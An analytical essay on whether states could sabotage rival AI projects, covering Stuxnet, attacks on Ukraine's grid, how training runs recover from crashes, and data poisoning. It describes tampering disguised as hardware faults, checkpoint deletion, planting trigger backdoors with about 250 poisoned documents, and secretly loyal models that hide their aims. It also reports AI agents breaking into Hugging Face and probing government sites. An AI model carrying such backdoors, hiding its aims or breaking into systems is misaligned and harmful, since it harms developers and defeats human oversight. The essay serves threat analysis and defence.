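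The size of the advantage can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier rows, the United States has about the same advantage in December 2025 as in August 2027, but the slowdown rises from under 1 percent to 10 percent. One reason, in Dean's account of the contest, is that neither country makes sabotage a priority until later. More capable AIs on both sides might also favor the attacker. The poll can't distinguish these explanations because it covered only one level of Chinese ability, a one-day horizon. By December 2027 DeepCent's AI can handle tasks that would take a top five-person team about two years of full-time work, and the forecast assumes that a given ratio still means much the same thing.

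The 50-fold advantage is an extrapolation. Dean starts from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional-level hacking competitions, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 25 hours. Real hacking involves more dead ends than competition problems, so Dean equates solving the whole set with a hacking horizon of only five hours. OpenBrain's AI reaches that level in December 2026. The benchmark can't measure progress beyond that point, so Dean extrapolates the horizon from the growth of the progress multiplier. The horizon then grows 40,000-fold in a year, to about a century of full-time work for the five-person team.

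This method is partly circular. DeepCent's December multiplier of 200 already includes the harm from sabotage, and Dean uses the multiplier as a guide to hacking ability. Without sabotage, the two companies' multipliers would be 1,053 and 333. If hacking horizons rise with multipliers as the companies' December figures suggest, the American advantage would then be about 16 times, below the poll's threshold. There may be a real feedback loop, since a project that loses research time ends up with weaker AIs to defend it. But slower research doesn't immediately make an existing model a worse hacker, so the 50-fold figure probably counts some of the damage twice.

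The estimates for Chinese attacks have even less support. No poll question covered what the weaker side could achieve, and OpenBrain's slowdown rises from 3 to 5 percent even as DeepCent falls further behind in hacking. Insiders could change these estimates a lot. Dean estimates that in April 2027, three of the 300 people with access to OpenBrain's most valuable secrets are leaking them to China, while one of DeepCent's 300 is leaking to the United States. Some of these people could presumably tamper with code as well as copy it, but the explanation of the slowdown figures focuses on AI hacking and doesn't mention insiders.

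### If attackers have the advantage

In a later LessWrong comment, Dean called sabotage between the projects "a bit more under-explored" and said the team was quite uncertain whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Dean thought that in a world more favorable to attackers, sabotage could slow both sides considerably and change the story quite a bit. The comment appears under the username romeo, which is identifiable as Dean's because the comment discusses choices the team made when writing the story and another commenter credits romeo with its security forecast.

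In the same comment, romeo says the working assumption was that the two sides' efforts would "roughly cancel out". This is hard to reconcile with a table in which one side loses 40 percent and the other loses 5 percent. The assumption fits the first half of 2027 better, since both slowdowns are tiny then, and it would fit August if the footnote's 10 percent were right.

Attacks that slow both companies by the same proportion can delay AI development even though they leave OpenBrain's relative lead unchanged. If both multipliers fell 40 percent in December 2027, to about 632 for OpenBrain and 200 for DeepCent, OpenBrain would still be 3.2 times as fast, but both would progress much more slowly. The delay might be short, however. Even if both multipliers fell 80 percent, OpenBrain's would be about 211, more than eight times its level in August. To hold back research that is accelerating this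 quickly, sabotage would have to stop nearly all of the work or begin well before the acceleration does.

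## What have past state cyber sabotage campaigns achieved?

No publicly known cyberattack has crippled a rival's strategic program for long. Of the two best-documented campaigns, one broke about one in nine of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the other cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine for a few hours. Each took at least a year and a half to prepare. Both countries recovered quickly, though Iran's program may have grown more slowly as a result.

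### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel created Stuxnet, malicious software designed to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed, and Iran needed thousands of them. Natanz is the nearest historical parallel to DeepCent's isolated site in AI 2027, because the enrichment program was vital to the government and the plant's control systems had no internet connection.

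The attackers behind Stuxnet registered servers in November 2005 and tested the software in the United States in early 2006, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. President George W. Bush then authorized the attack, and a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in Iran in the fall of 2007. Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* puts the full development time at five years, which presumably includes later versions.

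Stuxnet went unnoticed for nearly three years, partly because the attackers limited the damage. An early version closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one module of the Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security explained in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed in short bursts about a month apart while showing the operators normal readings. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz.

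In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges out of a peak of 8,692, according to an analysis of international inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges broke in a normal year, so Iran lost slightly more than a year's usual breakage within a few months. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium still rose over the same period and stayed higher afterward.

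Output could rise because most of the damage was in a module that was already enriching little uranium. That module had 12 cascades enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six by November, and 11 of its 18 cascades were disconnected by February 2010. If Stuxnet also caused the drop from 12 to six, it did more harm than one would infer from the number of broken machines, and better performance elsewhere in the plant hid that harm. But Albright and colleagues could not rule out that poor manufacturing caused the breakages.

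Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cited a January 2011 New York Times report that the attack had significantly disrupted and delayed the program. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) pointed out that enrichment had continued at a steady rate. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and argues that the attack may have helped Iran on balance.

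Albright takes a middle position. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that in February 2011 his institute called Stuxnet's effect significant but acknowledged that Iran had kept stockpiling uranium. A later review on *David Albright's Blog* concluded that Iran had largely recovered, but that the attack may have delayed the plant's expansion and the introduction of better centrifuges.

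Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which rules out a long stoppage. These figures don't show how fast the stockpile would have grown without Stuxnet, so they are consistent with a delay of some months to the plant's expansion or with almost no delay. CBS News reported that Iran had limited supplies of some metals it needed for new centrifuges, so losing the same number of centrifuges again might have set the program back further.

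In April 2021, another attack hit the electricity supply at Natanz. Officials and news reports disagreed about the cause and the damage, according to The Intercept (2021), so it is unclear what part hackers played. Iranian officials eventually acknowledged damage to centrifuges. Albright thinks the saboteurs wanted to destroy centrifuges, because power is easy to restore but a sudden blackout that also disables backup power can wreck spinning machines.

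### A computation that gave the wrong answer

Fast16, malware dating from 2005, falsified the results of simulated nuclear detonations. It resembles covert degradation of a training run more closely than Stuxnet does, because it targeted a computation. Its target was almost certainly Iran, and its maker was probably the United States, Israel or another ally.

The software acted only during full-scale simulations of the relevant kind. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so engineers who repeated a simulation on a different machine would still get a false result.

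The attackers adapted Fast16 to as many as ten versions of the simulation programs, which suggests that they followed the engineers' software updates for years. At one point they added support for an older version after a newer one. *Fast16*, a 2026 analysis by the security company Symantec, suggests that the engineers may have noticed something wrong and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then adapted to the change.

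Nobody knows how much delay this caused. Albright told Zero Day that it could have been very disruptive, because engineers would have wasted time trying to fix sound designs. Symantec also expects that it caused delay, but warns that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies in the results. It is also unclear which way the results misled people. Zero Day describes successful tests that looked like failures, while in one of Symantec's trials the tampering made the simulated material look more compressed than it was.

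### Ukraine's power grid

Russia's attacks on Ukraine provide better evidence about recovery because researchers know when the attacks began and when service returned. Maschmeyer compared five operations from 2014 to 2017. He attributed the first to Russian military intelligence and the other four to Sandworm, one of its hacking groups.

| Target or operation | Preparation | Immediate effect | Recovery |
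|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers disabled | Restored from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity | Within 6 hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Loss of power equivalent to the use of about 600,000 households | Within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Data on the computers permanently lost |
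| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected, mostly in Russia | Damage reversible |

In the 2015 attack, the hackers spent five months getting from the power companies' office computers to their control systems and another 14 months learning how to use them. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but did nothing about it. During the attack, the hackers also deleted data and flooded the companies' phone lines to hinder repairs. Staff restored the power anyway by operating the equipment manually.

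The hackers spent 31 months preparing for the 2016 attack, counting the 19 months before the first blackout. They used the extra year to develop software that could in theory damage equipment and cause outages lasting a few days, but a mistake in how they entered network addresses stopped the destructive part from working. The grid operator had also learned from the first attack and switched to manual control much faster.

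In October 2022 Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) describes this as part of a steady improvement in the group's abilities. That is hard to judge, because the attack coincided with a mass missile strike on Ukrainian cities and there seem to be no public figures for how many customers lost power or for how long. The group's earlier blackouts don't show steady improvement, since the second was much shorter than the first.

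The most damaging of these operations was NotPetya, which cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its GDP in 2017. The hackers hid it in an update to popular accounting software. It spread automatically to 65 countries, and its victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States responded with sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers. NotPetya is the only one of the five operations that Maschmeyer credits with a measurable effect on the balance of power, but Ukraine did not change its policy toward Europe.

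### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes these modest results to a general trade-off between speed, intensity (how serious or widespread the damage is) and control over the outcome. Hackers have to make someone else's system misbehave without its owner noticing, and improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry know less about the target and make more mistakes. Breaking into more systems increases the risk of discovery, and precise attacks require more study and usually fewer targets.

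Most of the cases show a trade-off between speed, damage and control. NotPetya was fast and destructive, but its makers lost control of it. They kept control of BadRabbit by relying on victims to install it, and it did little harm. Stuxnet was precise and damaged physical machines, but it took years and still spread beyond Natanz.

The Ukrainian evidence is a weak test of Maschmeyer's theory that speed, intensity and control trade off against each other. He doesn't measure the three on a common scale, and five operations by one country against another can't show how strict the trade-off is. As he acknowledges, none of them shows what happens when attackers increase speed alone. Haste may explain why the 2014 hackers overlooked the election commission's backups, but it doesn't explain the addressing mistake in 2016.

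Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs are real but thinks Maschmeyer underestimates what cyberattacks can do. One intrusion can open many networks, as when Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organizations through the software company SolarWinds. Many small attacks can also add up to more than a case-by-case assessment suggests. Healey adds that AI may favor attackers, and that states may have achieved little because they had not yet been willing to take bigger risks.

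In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that larger attacks are harder to control and that wanting to do more damage doesn't make causing it easier. That is true of a single operation, but a government that cares more can run many operations at once and accept that most will fail. Healey's point about cumulative effects therefore seems the most important for AI, since Dean's slowdown percentages describe a continuing campaign.

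Maschmeyer's original article also describes a possible exception for the United States and China. Nuclear weapons make open attacks between them so dangerous that even an inefficient cyberattack may be worth trying. But he expects the gains to be marginal, and to matter only if the rivals are closely matched and neither is growing exponentially. In AI 2027, the two companies are fairly close for much of 2027, but their research accelerates far too quickly to meet the second condition.

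### Which lessons apply to AI

The long preparation times make the failed American reprisal in AI 2027 more believable. The hackers have well under a year to study China's new AI zone, whereas Sandworm needed 19 months to cause a six-hour blackout. A government that wanted to be able to strike quickly would have to gain access long beforehand, which is probably one reason Chinese hackers have quietly maintained access to American utilities.

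AI could shorten this work. Fortune (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets, and that Anthropic believes the group works for the Chinese state. Much of Sandworm's preparation went into learning how unfamiliar equipment worked, and AI can probably help with that too. AI would help less with recruiting someone like the mole who installed Stuxnet.

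Attackers also tend to lose their access after a visible attack, because the victim looks for the intruders and fixes the weaknesses they used. Ukraine's faster recovery in 2016 shows that defenders also learn from experience. Stuxnet and Fast16 lasted longer because they stayed hidden. But an AI developer changes its code much more often than Iran's engineers changed their simulation software, so hidden tampering would probably have to be updated more often.

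A determined victim can recover even when replacements are hard to get. Iranian scientists replaced the broken centrifuges despite sanctions that banned the country from buying nuclear equipment, according to Israel National News's summary of a Washington Post article. An AI developer has an advantage Iran lacked, because a model is data and engineers can keep several copies of it. In this respect, the election commission's recovery in 2014 is a better guide than Natanz, though NotPetya shows what can happen to data without a safe copy.

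Like centrifuges, AI chips are physical, expensive and sometimes hard to replace. An attack that destroyed chips could therefore do lasting harm even if every checkpoint survived. Stuxnet's damage was limited partly because its makers wanted it to stay hidden, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could destroy without trying to stay hidden.

Stuxnet and Fast16 were meant to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations, so a delay of a few months could have been useful even if Iran later caught up. A few months might matter more in a close AI race, but a victim that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would also have more reason to rebuild quickly.

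### The public record on AI projects

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging an AI training run. The 2025 campaign against about 30 targets was espionage. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the agent was running on OpenAI's models, as DW reported, and no state was behind it. Small Wars Journal warns that Sandworm's methods could work against AI systems, but doesn't report a state using them that way. Barnett and Scher list which methods states might use, and how well they would work, as open research questions.

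This absence is only weak evidence that no such sabotage has happened. Fast16 came to public attention in 2017, about 12 years after its creation, and researchers didn't establish what it did until 2026. A successful covert attack on a training run might remain unknown for as long, particularly if the developer blamed its own engineering.

Some legal scholars think a state could sabotage a rival's AI development without breaking international law. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from West Point's law-of-war institute, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could corrupt the data sets China uses to develop AI. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. They also reject self-defense as a justification, because developing AI is not an armed attack.

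The harder legal question is whether poisoning the data would break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. That rule forbids coercion over matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think the answer depends mainly on the attacker's aim and that a carefully limited operation might be lawful, though they say they are not recommending one.

Their argument offers less legal justification for the attacks in the AGI scenarios. An operation meant to stop China from building AGI at all looks much more like coercion than one that makes a particular data set less useful. Destroying equipment would also be more likely to count as force. Several governments, including France, hold that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty even without coercion or force, so even limited data poisoning would be legally risky.

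## How quickly does a large training run recover from an interruption?

A large run usually recovers within minutes. Runs on big clusters break down several times a day even without sabotage, so developers have automated most of the restart process. A state that crashed a rival's run once would probably delay it by less than an hour.

### Why one bad chip stops the others

The largest models don't fit on a single chip, and one chip would take far too long to process the training data, so developers split both the model and the data across thousands of chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, and exchange results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. No chip can finish the step without the others' results, so if one fails or slows down, all the rest have to wait.

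The restart also involves the whole cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence at Meta. The system replaces the failed machine, reconnects all the chips, loads the latest checkpoint and runs a slow first step. Reconnecting alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Checkpoints limit how much work a crash destroys. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to adjust them and a record of the data already used. Meta saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, can save after every step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this slows training by less than 0.9 percent,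 because the machines do most of the copying in the background.

### How often runs fail

The best-known figures are from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and over 54 days the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions and traced about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. On average, it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption, including time spent saving progress.

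Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of one failure every 7.9 hours with 1,024 chips and one every 2.7 hours with 16,000. But operators also learn to prevent them. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA made failures 3.3 times less frequent on the cluster it used for a 6,144-chip run. Meta later trained on 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight chips per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, about the same rate as Llama 3 had on half as many chips.

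Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run that spanned several data centers and had hardware interruptions several times an hour. Google's system dropped the affected block of chips and continued on the rest at about 97 percent of full speed. The run lost tens of seconds per interruption instead of ten minutes or more.

| Source | Chips | Interruptions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
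| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | One every 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month run | 9,600 | About two a day | Up to 97% |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | One every 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, standard method | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) |
| Salpekar and colleagues, new method | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% (calculated) |

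The percentages in the last column don't all measure the same thing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the "goodput", or rate of effective training progress, as 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. But in Google's original report, 93.4 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks for debugging, so new progress took up about 89 percent of the time.

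Above 32,000 chips, the standard method starts to work poorly. Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training. The 18-minute estimate may be pessimistic. At the failure rate Meta measured on 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes and, with the same recovery time, could train 80 percent of the time. A new cluster probably has more faulty machines than one whose operators have had time to remove them, which could explain some of the difference.

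Meta's new method divides the cluster into 12 groups, each with its own full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 keep training. Salpekar and colleagues tested this once on 98,000 chips in four buildings by shutting down one group and bringing it back. Their 80 percent figure assumes that each failure still stops the whole cluster for three minutes, which seems to rely on two software fixes that Meta had not yet retested at that scale. In the test, the stalls added up to nearly five minutes, which would give about 72 percent, also far better than 44 percent.

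### What one crash costs

Developers have to decide how often to save. Saving too often holds up training, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the standard rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974. Let F be the average time between failures, S the time that each save holds up training, C the interval between saves, and R the time needed to restart. The time lost per failure is then

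(F / C) × S + C / 2 + R

The first term is the cost of all the saves made between one failure and the next. The second is the lost work, since a crash at a random moment comes on average halfway between two saves. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second, and the total is smallest when

C = √(2 × S × F)

Suppose a cluster fails every 3 hours and a save takes one minute. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. If an attacker forces one extra crash a day, the developer loses about 9.5 minutes of work on average. A 30-minute restart brings the loss to about 40 minutes, or 3 percent of the day. Thirty minutes is a high estimate, since Llama 3's training run lost less than 17 minutes per interruption.

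Saving in the background reduces the loss further. If each save holds up training for only one second, the best interval between saves falls to about two and a half minutes, and a crash destroys little more than a minute's work on average. Nearly all the lost time then comes from the restart, which developers have also shortened. ByteDance keeps spare machines running and ready to join. For most faults with a clear error message, it resumed training within two minutes, on average, of finding the faulty machine.

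At 40 minutes each, it would take more than 1,000 crashes to set a run back by a month, the delay that American hackers achieve with one attack in "Arms Race". To use up 40 percent of a run's time would take about 15 crashes a day. (Dean's 40 percent slowdown for DeepCent applies to research speed, so it isn't directly comparable, but it gives an idea of the effort involved.)

This arithmetic assumes that the developer restarts as soon as it can, which it will after a hardware fault. After a break-in, however, it might keep the run down for days while it looks for the intruder and checks what else has changed. Developers do stop training when they lose confidence in their systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had paused training for the second time in three months, until it had better safeguards.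 A crash that looked hostile could therefore delay a run by much more than 40 minutes, and the victim would have chosen most of that delay.

### What would cause a longer delay

An attacker who wants more than a brief interruption has to crash the run repeatedly, destroy the saved copies, keep the site out of action, or tamper with the run unnoticed.

Repeated crashes are hard to sustain because each one gives the victim a chance to find and close the attacker's way in. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that the attacker eventually runs out of usable methods. Ordinary failures provide some cover. On Meta's 32,000-chip cluster, staff and automated tools left only 7 of 678 interruptions in the "unknown" category, but a category such as "software bug" describes what broke and doesn't rule out sabotage. A few hostile crashes might be mistaken for ordinary failures, but fifteen a day would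 stand out on a cluster that normally has nine.

Destroying every checkpoint would do far more damage. Near the end of a run like Llama 3's, it would wipe out nearly two months of training. Developers keep several copies, but arrange them mainly to survive hardware faults. ByteDance stores its backups on machines that are unlikely to fail at the same time as those holding the originals, but this gives little protection against an intruder who has permission to delete both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes, keeping the last three checkpoints, and deleting older ones automatically. A developer that did only this would have checkpoints going back half an hour at most.

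A developer can limit the loss cheaply by copying a checkpoint each day to storage its network can't reach. It would then lose at most about a day of training, plus the time needed to clean and restart the cluster. A full checkpoint is several times as large as the weights because it also includes the optimizer's statistics, but even tens of terabytes is little for a company with a data center. The main drawback is that every additional copy of the weights gives spies another chance to steal them.

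To keep a site down for weeks, an attacker would have to damage equipment that the operator can't quickly replace, or cut off the site's power for longer than its backup supply lasts. Published recovery times are a poor guide to the effects of such an attack because they come from accidents that usually affect a few machines at once. ByteDance provides four spare machines for a job that uses 1,024, based on how many usually fail together. Google's Ironwood, a supercomputer of 9,216 chips, has 16 spare blocks of 64 chips when it runs four typical large jobs. An attacker could disable many more machines than these spares could replace, and the delay would then depend on repairs and deliveries instead of checkpoints.

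A checkpoint helps against hidden tampering only if it was saved before the tampering began, because later checkpoints include the damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore advise keeping checkpoints that go back further than the time it takes to detect an error. Even accidental faults of this kind are slow to fix. When ByteDance's runs produced invalid numbers, recovery took more than an hour on average.

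### When there is no single run to stop

Training across several sites makes a run harder to stop only if the remaining sites can continue when one is lost. If every chip must stay synchronized, adding sites only adds connections that can fail. In Meta's design, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, so losing a building would reduce computing capacity without losing progress. If Meta spread its 12 groups evenly over four buildings, the run could in principle continue at three-quarters speed after losing one, but at full scale Meta has tested only the loss of a single group.

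Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which groups of chips train independently on different data. The groups send parts of their models in the background to a central program, which combines what has arrived without waiting for groups that are late or offline. The team simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip failed once a year, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for standard training that could drop failed chips and continue, and 27 percent for standard training that couldn't.

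Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The method needs roughly a hundredth of the usual network capacity and works with a mixture of chip types, so a developer could use it to train one model across distant sites. DeepCent could have used it to spread out its chips instead of putting most of them beside one power station, but it would then have had more sites to guard. The central program would still be a shared point of failure, although the team splits it across several ordinary computers.

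Other results support this, but their test conditions are no closer to a real attack. *SPARe* (2026) simulates a cluster of 600,000 chips and finds that a more efficient way of duplicating work, combined with checkpoints, improves training time by 40 to 50 percent over the alternatives it tests. *FailBench* (2026) compares how different training designs handle crashes on only eight chips, so it is more useful for showing which designs halt than for estimating how much a failure would set back a large run.

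Much of an AI developer's work happens outside flagship runs. ByteDance's platform handled 778,135 language model training jobs in three months. This number doesn't show how the company divided its chips, and many of the jobs may have been tiny. Crashing one of them would hardly matter, and ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. To slow this kind of research, an attacker would have to disrupt something the jobs share, such as the cluster or its storage.

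In reinforcement learning, a model learns from practice tasks. Some machines run the model to produce answers, others score the answers, and a third set uses the scores to adjust the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that only the machines that adjust the weights need checkpoints. The rest lose only their current work in a crash, and a failed answer-producing machine can restart in under a minute. An attack on the answering or scoring machines would therefore slow training without undoing earlier progress.

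Continuous training also limits the harm from an interruption. If saboteurs interrupted Agent-2's daily updates in AI 2027, OpenBrain could keep using the previous day's model for research, whereas a developer whose first long training run stops halfway has only a half-trained model.

Barnett and Scher suggest that large pre-training runs, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, could be "relatively easy to sabotage". They say a small amount of post-training (further training of an existing model) could be very difficult to notice early and prevent. They give this as an example in a list of research questions and don't argue for it in detail, but the comparison is plausible. A pre-training run occupies an enormous cluster for months, so a rival can find it and has time to prepare an attack. A short post-training job could run on a much smaller cluster that nobody is watching.

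A run that is easy to find and interrupt isn't necessarily easy to delay, though, as Llama 3's 466 interruptions show. Agent-2's training also doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is post-training, but on such a large scale that China would have little trouble locating it. China would find it harder to make an interruption last.

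## Could a rival's model be degraded without the developer noticing?

An attacker could probably degrade a rival's model for a while without the developer noticing, but hiding the cause of the damage would be easier than hiding the damage. Researchers have planted narrow hidden behaviors in models with tiny amounts of poisoned data, and have observed faulty chips changing a model's weights without any visible sign. Neither result shows that an attacker could make a frontier model much worse in general without its developer noticing. However, a developer could see a run go badly for months and blame its hardware or engineers.

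### Code and insiders: the ByteDance case

The clearest public case of deliberate tampering with AI training involved an intern rather than a state. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company said that rumors of 8,000 affected chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated, and that its large models were not affected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The complaint alleged that the tampering took place in June and July 2024, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

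The two sides still disagree about how extensive the tampering was. In October 2026 the former intern said on a podcast that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times over ten days, because he objected to how that intern treated the rest of the group. Former colleagues then published a technical account in which the tampering lasted nearly five months, from March until they caught him on July 30. They say he made it look like unstable hardware and designed it to avoid monitoring. He had not publicly responded to the details when Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) appeared in mid-October.

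In iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the colleagues describe two affected projects, a small research project and a video generator that mattered to the company's strategy. In Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), they say the team took turns looking for the fault for months. A court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and the company has appealed.

If the colleagues are right, training kept failing, so the damage was obvious and only its cause stayed hidden. ByteDance's main training platform can restart within minutes of finding a faulty machine, but that speed depends on a clear error message. When a fault looks random, engineers can't tell which machine to replace.

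The case is still weak evidence about what a foreign government could do to a flagship model. The first project used fewer than 100 chips, and a company watches its most expensive runs far more closely than an intern's experiment. The intern also started with access and knowledge that a spy would need to acquire. But even by ByteDance's account, the tampering was spread over two months, and he did it without an intelligence agency's support and, as far as anyone has alleged, without any help.

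Tampering with training code could crash a run, waste computation, or make the model learn less from each step. Developers track how fast their chips work, so they should notice wasted computation fairly soon. Poor learning is harder to interpret because ordinary bugs have the same effect. Frequent code changes make a malicious change harder to spot, but they can also remove it by accident.

### Sabotage and subversion

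*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which lowers a model's performance, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. It ranks the attacks roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to carry out.

| Attack | Effect on the model | How easily a developer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run | Fairly easily, from benchmarks and performance monitoring |
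| Subversion: ideological bias | Slanted answers on political subjects | Fairly easily, by asking about those subjects repeatedly |
| Subversion: basic backdoor | Normal behavior until a trigger, such as a phrase, appears | With difficulty, because the trigger may never come up in tests |
| Subversion: secret loyalty | Works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger | With most difficulty, because the model would hide its aims |

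Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable of a sophisticated secret loyalty, but that models may be in the near future. They also think states are unlikely to sabotage models for now, because they see no urgent race to AGI between the United States and China. They consider sabotage more plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

Sabotage would suit a government that mainly wants to delay a rival's research, but it is easier to notice than a backdoor. A model with a well-made backdoor passes its tests and does AI research as well as a clean model would, so the backdoor causes no delay until the attacker triggers it or the developer finds it.

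Benchmarks may catch less sabotage than Banerjee and Aarne suggest, though. They work well when the developer knows what score to expect, but nobody knows exactly how well a new frontier model should score. Developers can forecast its performance from smaller runs, but a disappointing result might only mean the forecast was too optimistic. If the tampering affected the smaller runs too, the forecast would already be too low. A developer would be alarmed if a model lost half its ability, but could mistake a loss of a few percent for bad luck.

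### Training data

Anyone can add to the public text that language models learn from. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. A team from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

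The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data at random. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team counted an attack as successful if it raised their measure of incoherence by 50, and the poisoned models finished above 200.

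For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Under the older assumption, an attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German. In the other, already trained models learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

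Souly and colleagues wanted their poisoned models to keep their normal abilities, and in the experiments with harmful requests they confirmed on standard tests that general ability hardly changed. Their results therefore don't show that 250 documents can make a model worse at everything. A trigger is rare, so the model can learn it separately from everything else. To make a model bad at programming, an attacker would have to counteract all the good programming examples in its training data. The amount of poison needed would probably grow with the amount of good data, though the study didn't test this.

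It also left open whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was small by frontier standards.

Filtering training data gives only limited protection against poisoning. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as many. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003 percent of the text needed to train a very large model, if the number of poisoned documents required stays nearly constant up to that size. In what they call a "spray and pray" operation, the attacker would not know whether the developer had collected the documents or how many had got through the filter.

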